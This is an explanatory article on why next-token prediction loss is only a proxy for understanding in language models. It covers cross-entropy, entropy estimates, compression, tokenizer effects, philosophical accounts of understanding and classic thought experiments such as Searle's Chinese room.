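# Measuring understanding in neural networks: why prediction loss is only a proxy

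## Prediction loss: how next-word prediction is scored

A language model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Given the words "The train was late because of", it assigns a probability to every continuation in its vocabulary, with a fairly high one for "snow", a lower one for "engineering", and almost none for "marmalade". To measure how well the model predicts a text, a computer runs the model over it, looks up the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, and averages them. Measuring whether the model understands the text is much harder, because there is no agreed test for understanding, and people who disagree about whether a model understands often also disagree about what would count as a valid test.

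Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "marmalade" might be two or three tokens. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers repeatedly adjust the network's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gives more probability to the actual next token in a corpus, a large collection of text. The result is the base model. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training by reward), then shapes the base model into an assistant or a problem solver. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Developers score prediction on held-out data, which is text they kept out of training, because a model could otherwise do well by memorising the answers. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

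Psychologists use the term "construct" for a property that nobody can observe directly and that has to be inferred from indicators. Anxiety and understanding are both constructs. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. The construct validity of prediction scores is open to doubt. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) observe in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that people care about what models can do and how useful they are, which may not be the same as skill at predicting stretches of a large corpus.

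### The definition, with an example

Prediction loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Its technical name is cross-entropy. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln q(token | all the tokens before it)

where q is the model's probability and the sum runs over the tokens. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing. A token to which it gave very little probability adds a lot, and there is no upper limit.

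Suppose the text so far is "The train was", and the next four tokens turn out to be "late because of snow".

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| late | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| because | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| of | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| snow | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The last column adds up to 4.605. Dividing that by four gives a prediction loss of 1.151 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same loss is 1.661 bits.

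Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.151, or 3.16. It can also be calculated directly from the four probabilities, which multiply to 0.01. The fourth root of 0.01 is 0.316, and one divided by that is 3.16. "Log-perplexity" on a chart is the prediction loss itself. Perplexity can be read as an effective number of choices. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), illustrates this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", although three words remain possible at every step. The chapter also compares three simple models on 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. A model that uses only the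 frequency of each word has a perplexity of 962. Perplexity falls to 170 when the model also uses the previous word, and to 109 when it uses the previous two.

### The floor under the loss

Half of the total loss in the train example comes from the token "snow", and perhaps no predictor could have done much better. Fog, a strike or a broken signal would also fit, and even a reader who knew everything about railways could not tell which one the writer had in mind. So part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text, and part from the model's imperfect predictions. A short derivation separates the two.

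Take one context. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next, meaning the share of cases in which x would follow in an endless supply of text of the same kind, and let q(x) be the model's probability. Each time x turns up, it costs −ln q(x), and it turns up in a share p(x) of cases. The average cost is therefore

H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Now subtract Σ p(x) ln p(x) and add it back:

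H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p||q)

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even when the true probabilities are known. It does not depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p. It cannot be negative. Because ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, −KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] is at most Σ [q(x) − p(x)], which is zero because p and q each sum to one. The divergence is zero only when q and p agree everywhere.

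If one token follows a context 70 percent of the time and another follows it 30 percent of the time, the entropy is 0.611 nats. A model that assigns the tokens probabilities of 70 and 30 percent has an average loss equal to that entropy. A model that assigns 50 percent to each has an average loss of 0.693 nats. An overconfident model that assigns 90 and 10 percent has an average loss of 0.765 nats, even though it correctly ranks the more common token first.

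*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) averages the same split over all contexts and calls the two parts irreducible and reducible loss. A developer observes only their sum. A loss of 1.151 nats would be close to the best possible on text with an entropy of 1.1 nats, but poor on text with an entropy of 0.3. Nobody can calculate how close a model is to perfect prediction without knowing the text's entropy, which is still unknown for ordinary text after 75 years of attempts to estimate it.

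### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon's classic 1951 paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, tested next-character prediction with a person in place of the model. Shannon reasoned that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics, which guessing brings out. The subject saw the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guessed the next character from the 26 letters and the space. In one run, the subject had a single guess for each character and got 89 of 129 right, or 69 percent. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible. In another version, the subject kept guessing until the answer was right. Of 102 characters, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for only 8.

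To estimate entropy from guesses, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who always made the same guesses. Given only a list of how many guesses each character took (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on), the twin could guess along and recover the original text. The list therefore holds all the information in the text, and its entropy is easy to bound from above because it consists mostly of ones. This gives an upper bound on the entropy of the text. The frequencies of first, second and later guesses also give a lower bound, but Shannon could prove it only for an ideal predictor, one that always guesses characters in order of their true probability. He believed, based on rough calculations, that it also held for human guessers.

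For the main experiment, Shannon drew a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With no preceding letters known, the lower and upper bounds on entropy were 3.19 and 4.03 bits per character. With 100 letters known, they fell to 0.6 and 1.3. Characters picked at random from the same alphabet would carry about 4.76 bits each, so most of an English page is predictable from the rest.

Shannon's numbers came from a single subject, his wife, according to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. They reran the game online with 683 people and collected 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their lowest directly measured upper bound was 1.41 bits per character, and extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22. One weakness is that they could not stop participants from looking the sentences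 up. They also describe a variant by Cover and King, in which subjects bet on every possible next character instead of guessing one at a time. Betting yields a full set of probabilities, as a language model does, but most of Ren and colleagues' volunteers gave up on it because it was so tedious.

Researchers now use language models to estimate the entropy of text. A model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the text it predicts, because KL(p||q) is never negative. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter model over 925 short stories from Reddit and measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, this is roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range.

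The agreement with Shannon's estimates does not hold for longer contexts. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave four models up to about 10,000 characters of web text. At 100 characters, the results lay within Shannon's bounds. Beyond that, the loss kept falling slowly to the end of the range, with no sign of levelling off, whereas Shannon had thought his own data approached a plateau at around 100 letters. Scheibner and colleagues consider their curves compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character falls towards zero as the context grows without limit, though far more slowly than the early data implied. Poetry was harder to predict, and its loss did seem to reach a plateau.

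The other way to estimate the floor is to train models of increasing size, fit a curve to their losses and see where the curve levels off, but the result depends on the formula used for the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted two published formulas to the same 117 training runs on program code. Both matched the data to within about 1 percent on average, but one put the floor at about 0.22 and the other at zero. A larger check run reached a loss of 0.254, of which about 86 percent is irreducible under the first formula and none under the second. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, working with web text from August 2026, assume a floor of 0.317 nats per byte but allow anything from 0.260 to 0.334. For a model with a loss of 0.40 on that text, the possible improvement would be between 0.07 and 0.14, so even this careful attempt leaves a twofold uncertainty.

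### A predictor is a compressor

Shannon's twin example includes the idea that a good predictor can shorten a text. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, makes this idea exact. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which the train sentence can illustrate.

A sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible next tokens, giving each a piece as wide as its probability. "Late" has probability 0.5, so its piece is 0.5 wide. The sender divides that piece in the same way for the next token, and "because" gets a quarter of it, a width of 0.125. "Of" reduces the width to 0.1, and "snow" reduces it to 0.01. Any number inside this last piece identifies all four tokens, because a receiver with the same model can make the same divisions and see which pieces the number falls into. Eight binary digits are always enough to specify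 a number in a piece that wide. The theoretical ideal is the base-2 logarithm of 100, or 6.64 bits, which is 1.661 bits per token, the same as the loss calculated earlier.

The overhead is at most about two bits for the whole message, so for all but very short texts, the size of the compressed file is effectively the prediction loss times the number of tokens. Training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress its corpus. Conversely, any compression program implies probabilities, because one can treat a continuation as more likely the fewer bits it adds to the file. This equivalence between prediction and compression does not alone establish that compression amounts to intelligence.

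Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, carried out the procedure with three models from the open Qwen3 family and compared them with gzip, a common compression program. Two of the texts appeared a year after the models' release, so the models could not have memorised them. The results are in bits per byte. One plain English letter takes up one byte, and uncompressed text uses 8 bits per byte.

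| Text | gzip | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news articles, 2026 | 3.03 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| *Magnifica humanitas*, papal encyclical, 2026 | 2.74 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| *Finnegans Wake* | 3.68 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.87 |

These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs to decode anything. Even the smallest of the three takes up 600 megabytes, against one megabyte of news. Including the weights brings the total to about 4,800 bits per byte of news, compared with 8 for uncompressed text. Greene estimates that it would take nearly three gigabytes of such text before the smallest model beat an ordinary compressor. Sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the weights by starting from the same untrained network and training it in step, with each batch of text sent before both sides learn from it. The length of the message is then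 the sum of all the losses during training, or the area under the training curve. The model's size doesn't matter when the aim is only to compare how well finished models predict, but anyone who wants to argue from short codes to simple explanations has to count the size of the explanation too.

### Why the score is easy to use

Text supplies the correct answers for scoring next-word prediction, since each answer is the token that actually follows, but it supplies no such answers for scoring understanding. To score prediction, nobody has to write questions, label data or judge answers, and a few million more test items require only a few million more words of text.

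The loss also reflects small changes in a model's predictions. If the model's probability for "snow" rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the loss on that token falls by 0.095 nats. A test that marked only the model's first choice right or wrong would miss this change if that choice were still another word. Gundlach and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that an ideal observer needs an amount of text inversely proportional to the gap between two models' losses to tell which model predicts better. Halving the gap doubles the text needed, but text is easy to obtain.

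A third advantage is less obvious and probably matters more. The model with a 70–30 context did best by giving the true probabilities and had nothing to gain by hedging or exaggerating. In general, any departure from the true probabilities in the corpus raises the prediction loss on average. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) points out that accuracy lacks this property because it depends only on which option the model ranks first. A model that gives the right option a probability of 51 percent gets the same mark as one that gives it 99 percent.

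### What the number depends on

A prediction loss always describes performance on a particular corpus. In Greene's table, the same model, the largest one, scores 0.56 on an encyclical and 1.87 on *Finnegans Wake*. Program code is generally easier to predict than prose, since its syntax is strict and programmers repeat themselves. OpenAI's published loss curves, which Raschka discusses, come from code. Other developers use a mixture, such as the held-out set in *Byte Language Models* (2026), which has 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and code. The average loss over such a collection depends on how much of each kind of text its developers chose to include. A different mix would give a different number and might even rank two models differently.

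The text must also be new to the model. Jurafsky and Martin warn that test sentences that also appear in the training data receive artificially high probabilities. Even without this overlap, developers who check the same test set after every change will gradually tune the model to it. For models trained on much of the public internet, the safest held-out text is text written after training ended. Greene chose material from 2026 for this reason, as did Ravanbakhsh and colleagues.

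Loss also depends on context length, because the first tokens of a passage are harder to predict than later ones. Delétang and colleagues found that LZMA2, an ordinary compressor, shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 23 percent of its size when it can look back over the whole file, but only to 50 percent when it has to compress each stretch of 2,048 bytes separately. Scheibner and colleagues followed a language model through training and found that its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their best, while those from long contexts kept improving. Losses measured with different context lengths are therefore not comparable, even on the same text.

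Finally, the loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are scored on the same 1,000-byte passage. The first splits it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, a perplexity of 7.4. The second splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 2.4 nats per token, a perplexity of 11.0. The first model has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 250 × 2.0 = 500 nats, while the second's is 200 × 2.4 = 480. The second model therefore gave the whole passage a probability nearly 500 million times higher. Its tokens are longer, so each one is harder to predict, but there are fewer of them.

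The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, which belong to the text and do not vary from model to model:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats ÷ ln 2)

For the first model this gives 0.25 × 2.0 ÷ 0.693 = 0.721, and for the second 0.20 × 2.4 ÷ 0.693 = 0.692, which correctly ranks the second model as better. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends this measure, along with perplexity per word or per byte, to avoid dependence on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Perplexity per token is comparable only between models with identical vocabularies.

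Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo show this by scoring untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Their bits per byte still differ from one tokenizer to another. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best, and two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differ by 0.88 bits per byte, which is more than the entire loss of any of the trained models on Greene's news articles. These differences arise because the standard methods build tokens out of common strings of letters. Even picking such tokens at random is more likely to produce ordinary English than gibberish, so the tokenizer contains some information about the language before training starts.

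Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that when untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions, no measure can have all three of these properties: only the true probabilities get the best score, two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two. That seems the right choice for comparing finished models, since a head start from the tokenizer is a real advantage in predicting text. But the score then reflects the model and its tokenizer together, so a difference between two systems may not come from anything either network learned.

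## Understanding: what the word is taken to mean

Researchers who agree on everything a model does can still disagree about whether it understands. A 2022 survey asked specialists in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51 percent said it could and 49 percent said it could not. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe the two camps. One pointed to fluent conversation and high benchmark scores. The other held that models had learned the form of language without its meaning, because they had no experience of the world that language describes. Models have improved greatly since then, but Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, still find no rigorous definition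 that everyone accepts.

People often ask whether a machine understands without saying what it is supposed to understand. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recommend asking whether a particular system understands a particular target. The system might be a trained model on its own or the same model with access to the web, and the target might be English grammar, contract law or a grieving patient. The answer for one combination implies little about the others.

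### Knowledge, success and experience

Philosophers often use the example of a house fire to distinguish understanding from knowledge. A father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The boy now knows why it burned down, but he has no idea how a wire could start a fire. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, concludes from such cases that understanding why requires more than knowing why. But on a view that goes back to Aristotle, understanding something means knowing its causes, and a defender of that view can reply that the boy knows too few of them. On either view, a single fact learned from someone else is not enough for understanding.

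Understanding also comes in degrees. Wei gives the example of a child who says the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round. That answer is good enough for a classroom but not for an astrophysics seminar, and a student who does well in the seminar might not satisfy a panel of experts. A yes-or-no test of understanding therefore needs a standard, and changing the standard can change the result for the same person.

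Memorised knowledge can look exactly like understanding as long as nothing goes wrong. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, recalls a fellow graduate student who saved time in an exam by memorising an entire logic proof. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost, whereas a seasoned logician remembers a few central ideas and rebuilds the rest.

Success at a task is just as ambiguous. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark in which a model had to choose which of two statements fitted a short argument. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When they removed these clues, BERT did little better than guessing.

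Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances and gets 83 percent of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 percent. A scientist who thinks that understanding consists in performance has to rank LOOK-UP higher, but one who treats performance only as evidence of understanding can prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance. EQUATION can also answer for times missing from the table.

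Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that the word "understanding" is useful, in reply to philosophers who advise dropping it and speaking only of competence. Patients cannot watch a doctor handle every kind of case, and a good record on routine cases may not carry over to an unusual one. Asking the doctor a few searching questions about why a treatment works is quicker and often more informative. On this view, people look for understanding because it is a sign of competence that will hold up in new conditions.

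Whether understanding requires consciousness is a separate question. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a poor explanation can leave people fully satisfied, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives conspiracy theories as an example. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. Some kinds of understanding may still depend on experience. Chen and colleagues cite the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is, meaning that she has not experienced it, even if she knows the word. They suggest that experience may be the only way to acquire such understanding without being part of it. There is no accepted measure of experience, so if the definition of understanding required it, no current test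 could show whether a machine understands.

### Connections, abilities and compression

Philosophers most often start from the idea that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts fit together. Jonathan Kvanvig describes this as grasping explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm as seeing how the parts of something relate. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the idea with a car. A novice driver may know the rule to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that fluid circulates through the radiator to cool the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, and can use this knowledge to work out which repair will help.

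Philosophers disagree about where these connections are. Kvanvig and others who stress coherence place them among the contents of a person's beliefs. Others, including Grimm, place them in the world, as relations of dependence such as that between damp air and a rusting metal bar. On this view, beliefs represent these relations as a map of Manhattan represents its streets. People who grasp one kind of connection usually grasp the other, but a language model might in principle learn how sentences about rust relate to one another without representing anything about metal.

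"Grasp" is also a metaphor, and Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complained that writers usually don't explain what it means. Queloz and Beckmann propose that grasping connections means having a mental model, an internal representation that matches the subject's structure closely enough to support prediction, explanation and "what if" reasoning. For an AI system this would be a world model. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, adds that such a model must track real regularities and have stable links to its target. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet these conditions, but that their understanding is "fractured", meaning that it only weakly unifies what they have learned and its symbols do not line up with the target. Evidence for this kind of understanding has to come from inside the system. *Mechanistic Indicators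 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts such understanding into three tiers.

But an internal model might have no effect on behaviour. If brain scans showed that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the student kept misapplying it, few teachers would say that the student understood it. This is one reason to define understanding by abilities instead. Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why something is true can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. De Regt's test for scientists is whether they can see roughly what follows from a theory without doing the exact calculation. James Woodward emphasises the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

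On an ability account, the evidence for understanding is behaviour, especially in situations new to the person or system. It is hard to know how far to generalise from that behaviour. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum, and no finite set of results can establish which.

Wilkenfeld's account combines a representation with an ability. One person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Wilkenfeld measures the length by adding two parts, which Queloz and Beckmann write as

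L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data D given the model. The second term is the prediction loss added up over the whole text, so the loss doesn't measure the first term, the size of the model. When both terms are counted, EQUATION does better than LOOK-UP because one line of algebra replaces a table of any length, though it needs some corrections for air resistance.

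Wilkenfeld concedes that a proof can be compressed without helping anyone to understand it, for example by using a quick rule for a run of similar symbols. He answers that his account concerns people, who would hardly ever compress a proof in that way. This may be true, but his answer doesn't work for machines, which can easily do so.

Queloz and Beckmann illustrate this with Johannes Kepler, who reduced Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by writing them in shorthand, but no one could use the shorthand to predict where Venus will be next month. Both compressions exploit a real pattern, one in the planets and the other in the notation. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding makes compression possible but is not the same thing, and that we should ask which structure a compressor has picked up. Brevity can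 even hinder understanding. Logicians can build "and", "or" and "not" out of a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, but "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), which is harder to read.

### Meaning and things outside language

John Searle, Stevan Harnad, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller all hold that symbols mean nothing to a system unless they are connected to something other than symbols. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese. He proposed that basic words get their meaning from the ability to recognise, through the senses, the things they name, and that other words build on those. Bender and Koller, two linguists, argued in 2020 that meaning is a relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, so a system trained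 only on form cannot learn meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", a word that a language model can use without ever having felt a tickle.

On this account, the evidence includes a system's history. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". One can find out what the label refers to by looking at the training pictures for that class, which were of strawberries. Some philosophers use the same reasoning to defend language models. They argue that the people who wrote about strawberries had seen and eaten them, and that their text connects the model to strawberries, much as the name "Napoleon" connects today's speakers to a man none of them has met. Critics reply that an indirect connection is not enough without senses or an intention to communicate. Many current models also take in images and sound, so the argument about text-only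 systems does not directly apply to them.

### A definition built from questions

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) treat understanding as an ability and define it precisely enough to use in calculations. They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept. They argue that if all of an agent's behaviour fits the claim that it understands, looking inside the agent adds nothing.

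They describe a domain by four things: a set of questions, a probability for each question (which can reflect how common or important it is), a set of possible answers, and a scoring function S that gives each answer between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". "I don't know" is always a possible answer. It would score badly as a reply to "What is 1 + 1?" and well on a question that nobody has settled. An agent understands the domain if it meets two conditions:

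average of S over the questions ≥ PG

probability of an answer with S = 0 ≤ RID

PG is a passing grade, such as 0.7, and RID is a very small number. A tester can choose RID by deciding how many questions the agent should get through without a ridiculous answer. For a 95 percent chance of getting through 100 questions, (1 − RID)^100 = 0.95, so RID is 0.00051, or about one answer in 2,000. The limit is above zero because even people whom everyone credits with understanding have occasional lapses.

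No tester can ask every question in a large domain, but a random sample can give high confidence. If the agent's true rate of ridiculous answers is r, the chance that n random questions turn up none is (1 − r)^n. When r is 0.003, 1,000 questions turn up none 5 percent of the time, so a test of 1,000 questions with no ridiculous answers rules out only rates above 0.003, with 95 percent confidence. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a related bound for the average score.

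| Questions asked | Lower bound on the true average, if the sample average is 0.9 | Upper bound on the rate of ridiculous answers, if the sample has none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 | 0.0295 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.0003 |

A hundred questions are enough to show that this agent scores above a passing grade of 0.7. Showing that it gives ridiculous answers at a rate below 0.00051 takes about 5,800 questions with no ridiculous answers. Three ridiculous answers in 10,000 would raise the upper bound on that rate to 0.0009, and the test would have to continue. If a human judge costs $10 per answer, judging 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the expense recurs with every new version of the model.

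Explanations can reduce the number of questions a test needs. If a domain is half multiplication and half literature, and the agent gives a correct procedure for multiplying, the tester can credit it for that half and ask only about literature. Each literature question then replaces about two of the original questions when checking for ridiculous answers, and up to four when estimating the average score. This assumes that the agent actually used the procedure and would always apply it correctly, but neither assumption is safe for a language model.

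Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the models of 2024 passed only in narrow domains, such as naming capital cities. That verdict is old, but people can still apply the definition to any later model. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the questions and score the answers, which is easy for arithmetic but requires a judge who already understands the subject for Buddhism, one of their examples of something people understand.

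### Three thought experiments

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules, which tell him how to match characters by their shapes and which characters to pass back. The people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than this man does, so running a program cannot be sufficient for understanding.

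The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. But this assumes that the man would himself understand whatever goes on in his head, which his opponents deny. The story also leaves out what the rulebook contains, and several accounts of understanding depend on that.

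In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had written down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing. The machine would search this list for a conversation that begins with what the two sides have typed so far, and print the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but only by retrieving what its programmers wrote. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

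The usual objection is that nobody could build such a machine. The loss that Zhong and colleagues measured on Reddit stories, 2.56 nats per token, corresponds to about 13 effective choices at each step. After 72 tokens, which is a few sentences, there are roughly 10^80 possible texts, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that converses well for an hour must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations. Block accepted that his machine was impossible in practice, but held that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He seems right about definitions, but the objection shows that long, open-ended conversation is still good evidence. The same argument doesn't support a fixed benchmark of 1,000 questions, because any computer can easily store the answers.

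In Bender and Koller's story, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen the things the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

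Critics reply that the relations among words carry much meaning by themselves, and that people's writing contains information about the things they encounter, including sticks and bears. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model trains on the writing of millions, some of whom have dealt with bears. The octopus may therefore fail because its corpus is too small. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless answers, but current models give workable advice. They could still defend their claim about meaning by saying that a useful answer lacks a speaker's intent, but then no behaviour could count against the claim.

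The accounts give different verdicts on the three cases:

| Account | Searle's room | Block's machine | The octopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp of connections | Depends on whether the rules model the subject | No: it stores replies without relating them | Depends on what it has worked out from the messages |
| Abilities, including the pragmatic definition | Yes, for the system as a whole | Yes, within the stored length | Yes for small talk, no for the bear |
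| Compression | Depends on the length of the rulebook | No: the store is as long as the output | Some, about the islanders' messages |
| Meaning tied to the world | No | No, unless the programmers' contact counts | No, unless the islanders' contact counts |

### Why nobody can measure understanding directly

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has looked at its internal representations, another at its benchmark scores, a third at its training history and the fourth at whether it has any experience of anxiety. All four could have their facts right and still disagree. Philosophers also dispute basic features of understanding, such as whether false assumptions can be part of it. Physicists, for example, learn a great deal from frictionless planes, which do not exist. Walters, in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*,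 cites J. D. Trout's view that most of the central features of understanding are still in dispute.

Even if researchers agreed on what understanding is, there would be too many signs of it to check. Pairs of whole numbers up to a million, combined with the four arithmetic operations, make about four trillion questions. A sample of 10,000 would cover one in 400 million. Random sampling works for arithmetic because a computer can generate the questions and mark the answers. Nobody has a comparable list of questions for law or medicine, and a tester who samples from the wrong list will precisely measure something other than understanding of the subject.

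The same behaviour can also have different causes. Queloz and Beckmann think that explaining well, predicting accurately and coping with hard cases are good signs of understanding in people, because people struggle to do all three consistently without a mental model. A machine with far more memory might manage some of them without such a model. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam without the legal experience, and perhaps without the ability to generalise, that the exam indicates in a human candidate.

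Failures are also hard to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 answered correctly when asked what the character believes is inside. When the experimenter made the bag transparent, the model still attributed the false belief to the character. The experimenter took this as a sign that the model could not represent other people's beliefs. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they explained that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag, so the errors often came from gaps in the model's knowledge of bags.

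Finally, no trusted instrument exists for checking a new test of understanding. Measuring temperature once posed the same problem, as the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, experimenters needed another way to know the temperature, and every other way relied on a similar assumption about another substance.

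They solved this circular problem in stages. Early instruments showed only "warmer" or "cooler", and people trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch. Later, people used the instruments to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but the instrument gives a single reading. Experimenters also looked for events that always happen at the same temperature, and learned to control the conditions under which water boils. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with each other across their whole range. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed more closely, even with air of different densities, so Regnault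 preferred them. Physicists only later used Lord Kelvin's theoretical definition of temperature as a standard for correcting their instruments.

The history is encouraging because it shows that measurement can begin before anyone has settled a definition. Researchers can start from clear cases, such as the logician and the student who memorised the proof, and check whether a test gives the same result when they reword its questions. But understanding differs from temperature in several ways. Heat flows from the hotter of two bodies to the colder one, which ranks them regardless of what anyone believes. No such process ranks one system's understanding of French against another's understanding of law, and understanding may not be a single quantity. It also has no fixed reference point like boiling water. The clear cases are all human, and researchers dispute whether the signs that work for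 humans also work for machines.

Agreement between tests of understanding is weaker evidence than agreement between thermometers. Two benchmarks can agree because they share an accidental clue, such as the word "not", which BERT relied on, or because the answers to both were in the training text. Developers can also train a model on the tests that others use to judge it, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the temperature of water.

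## Testing understanding with questions

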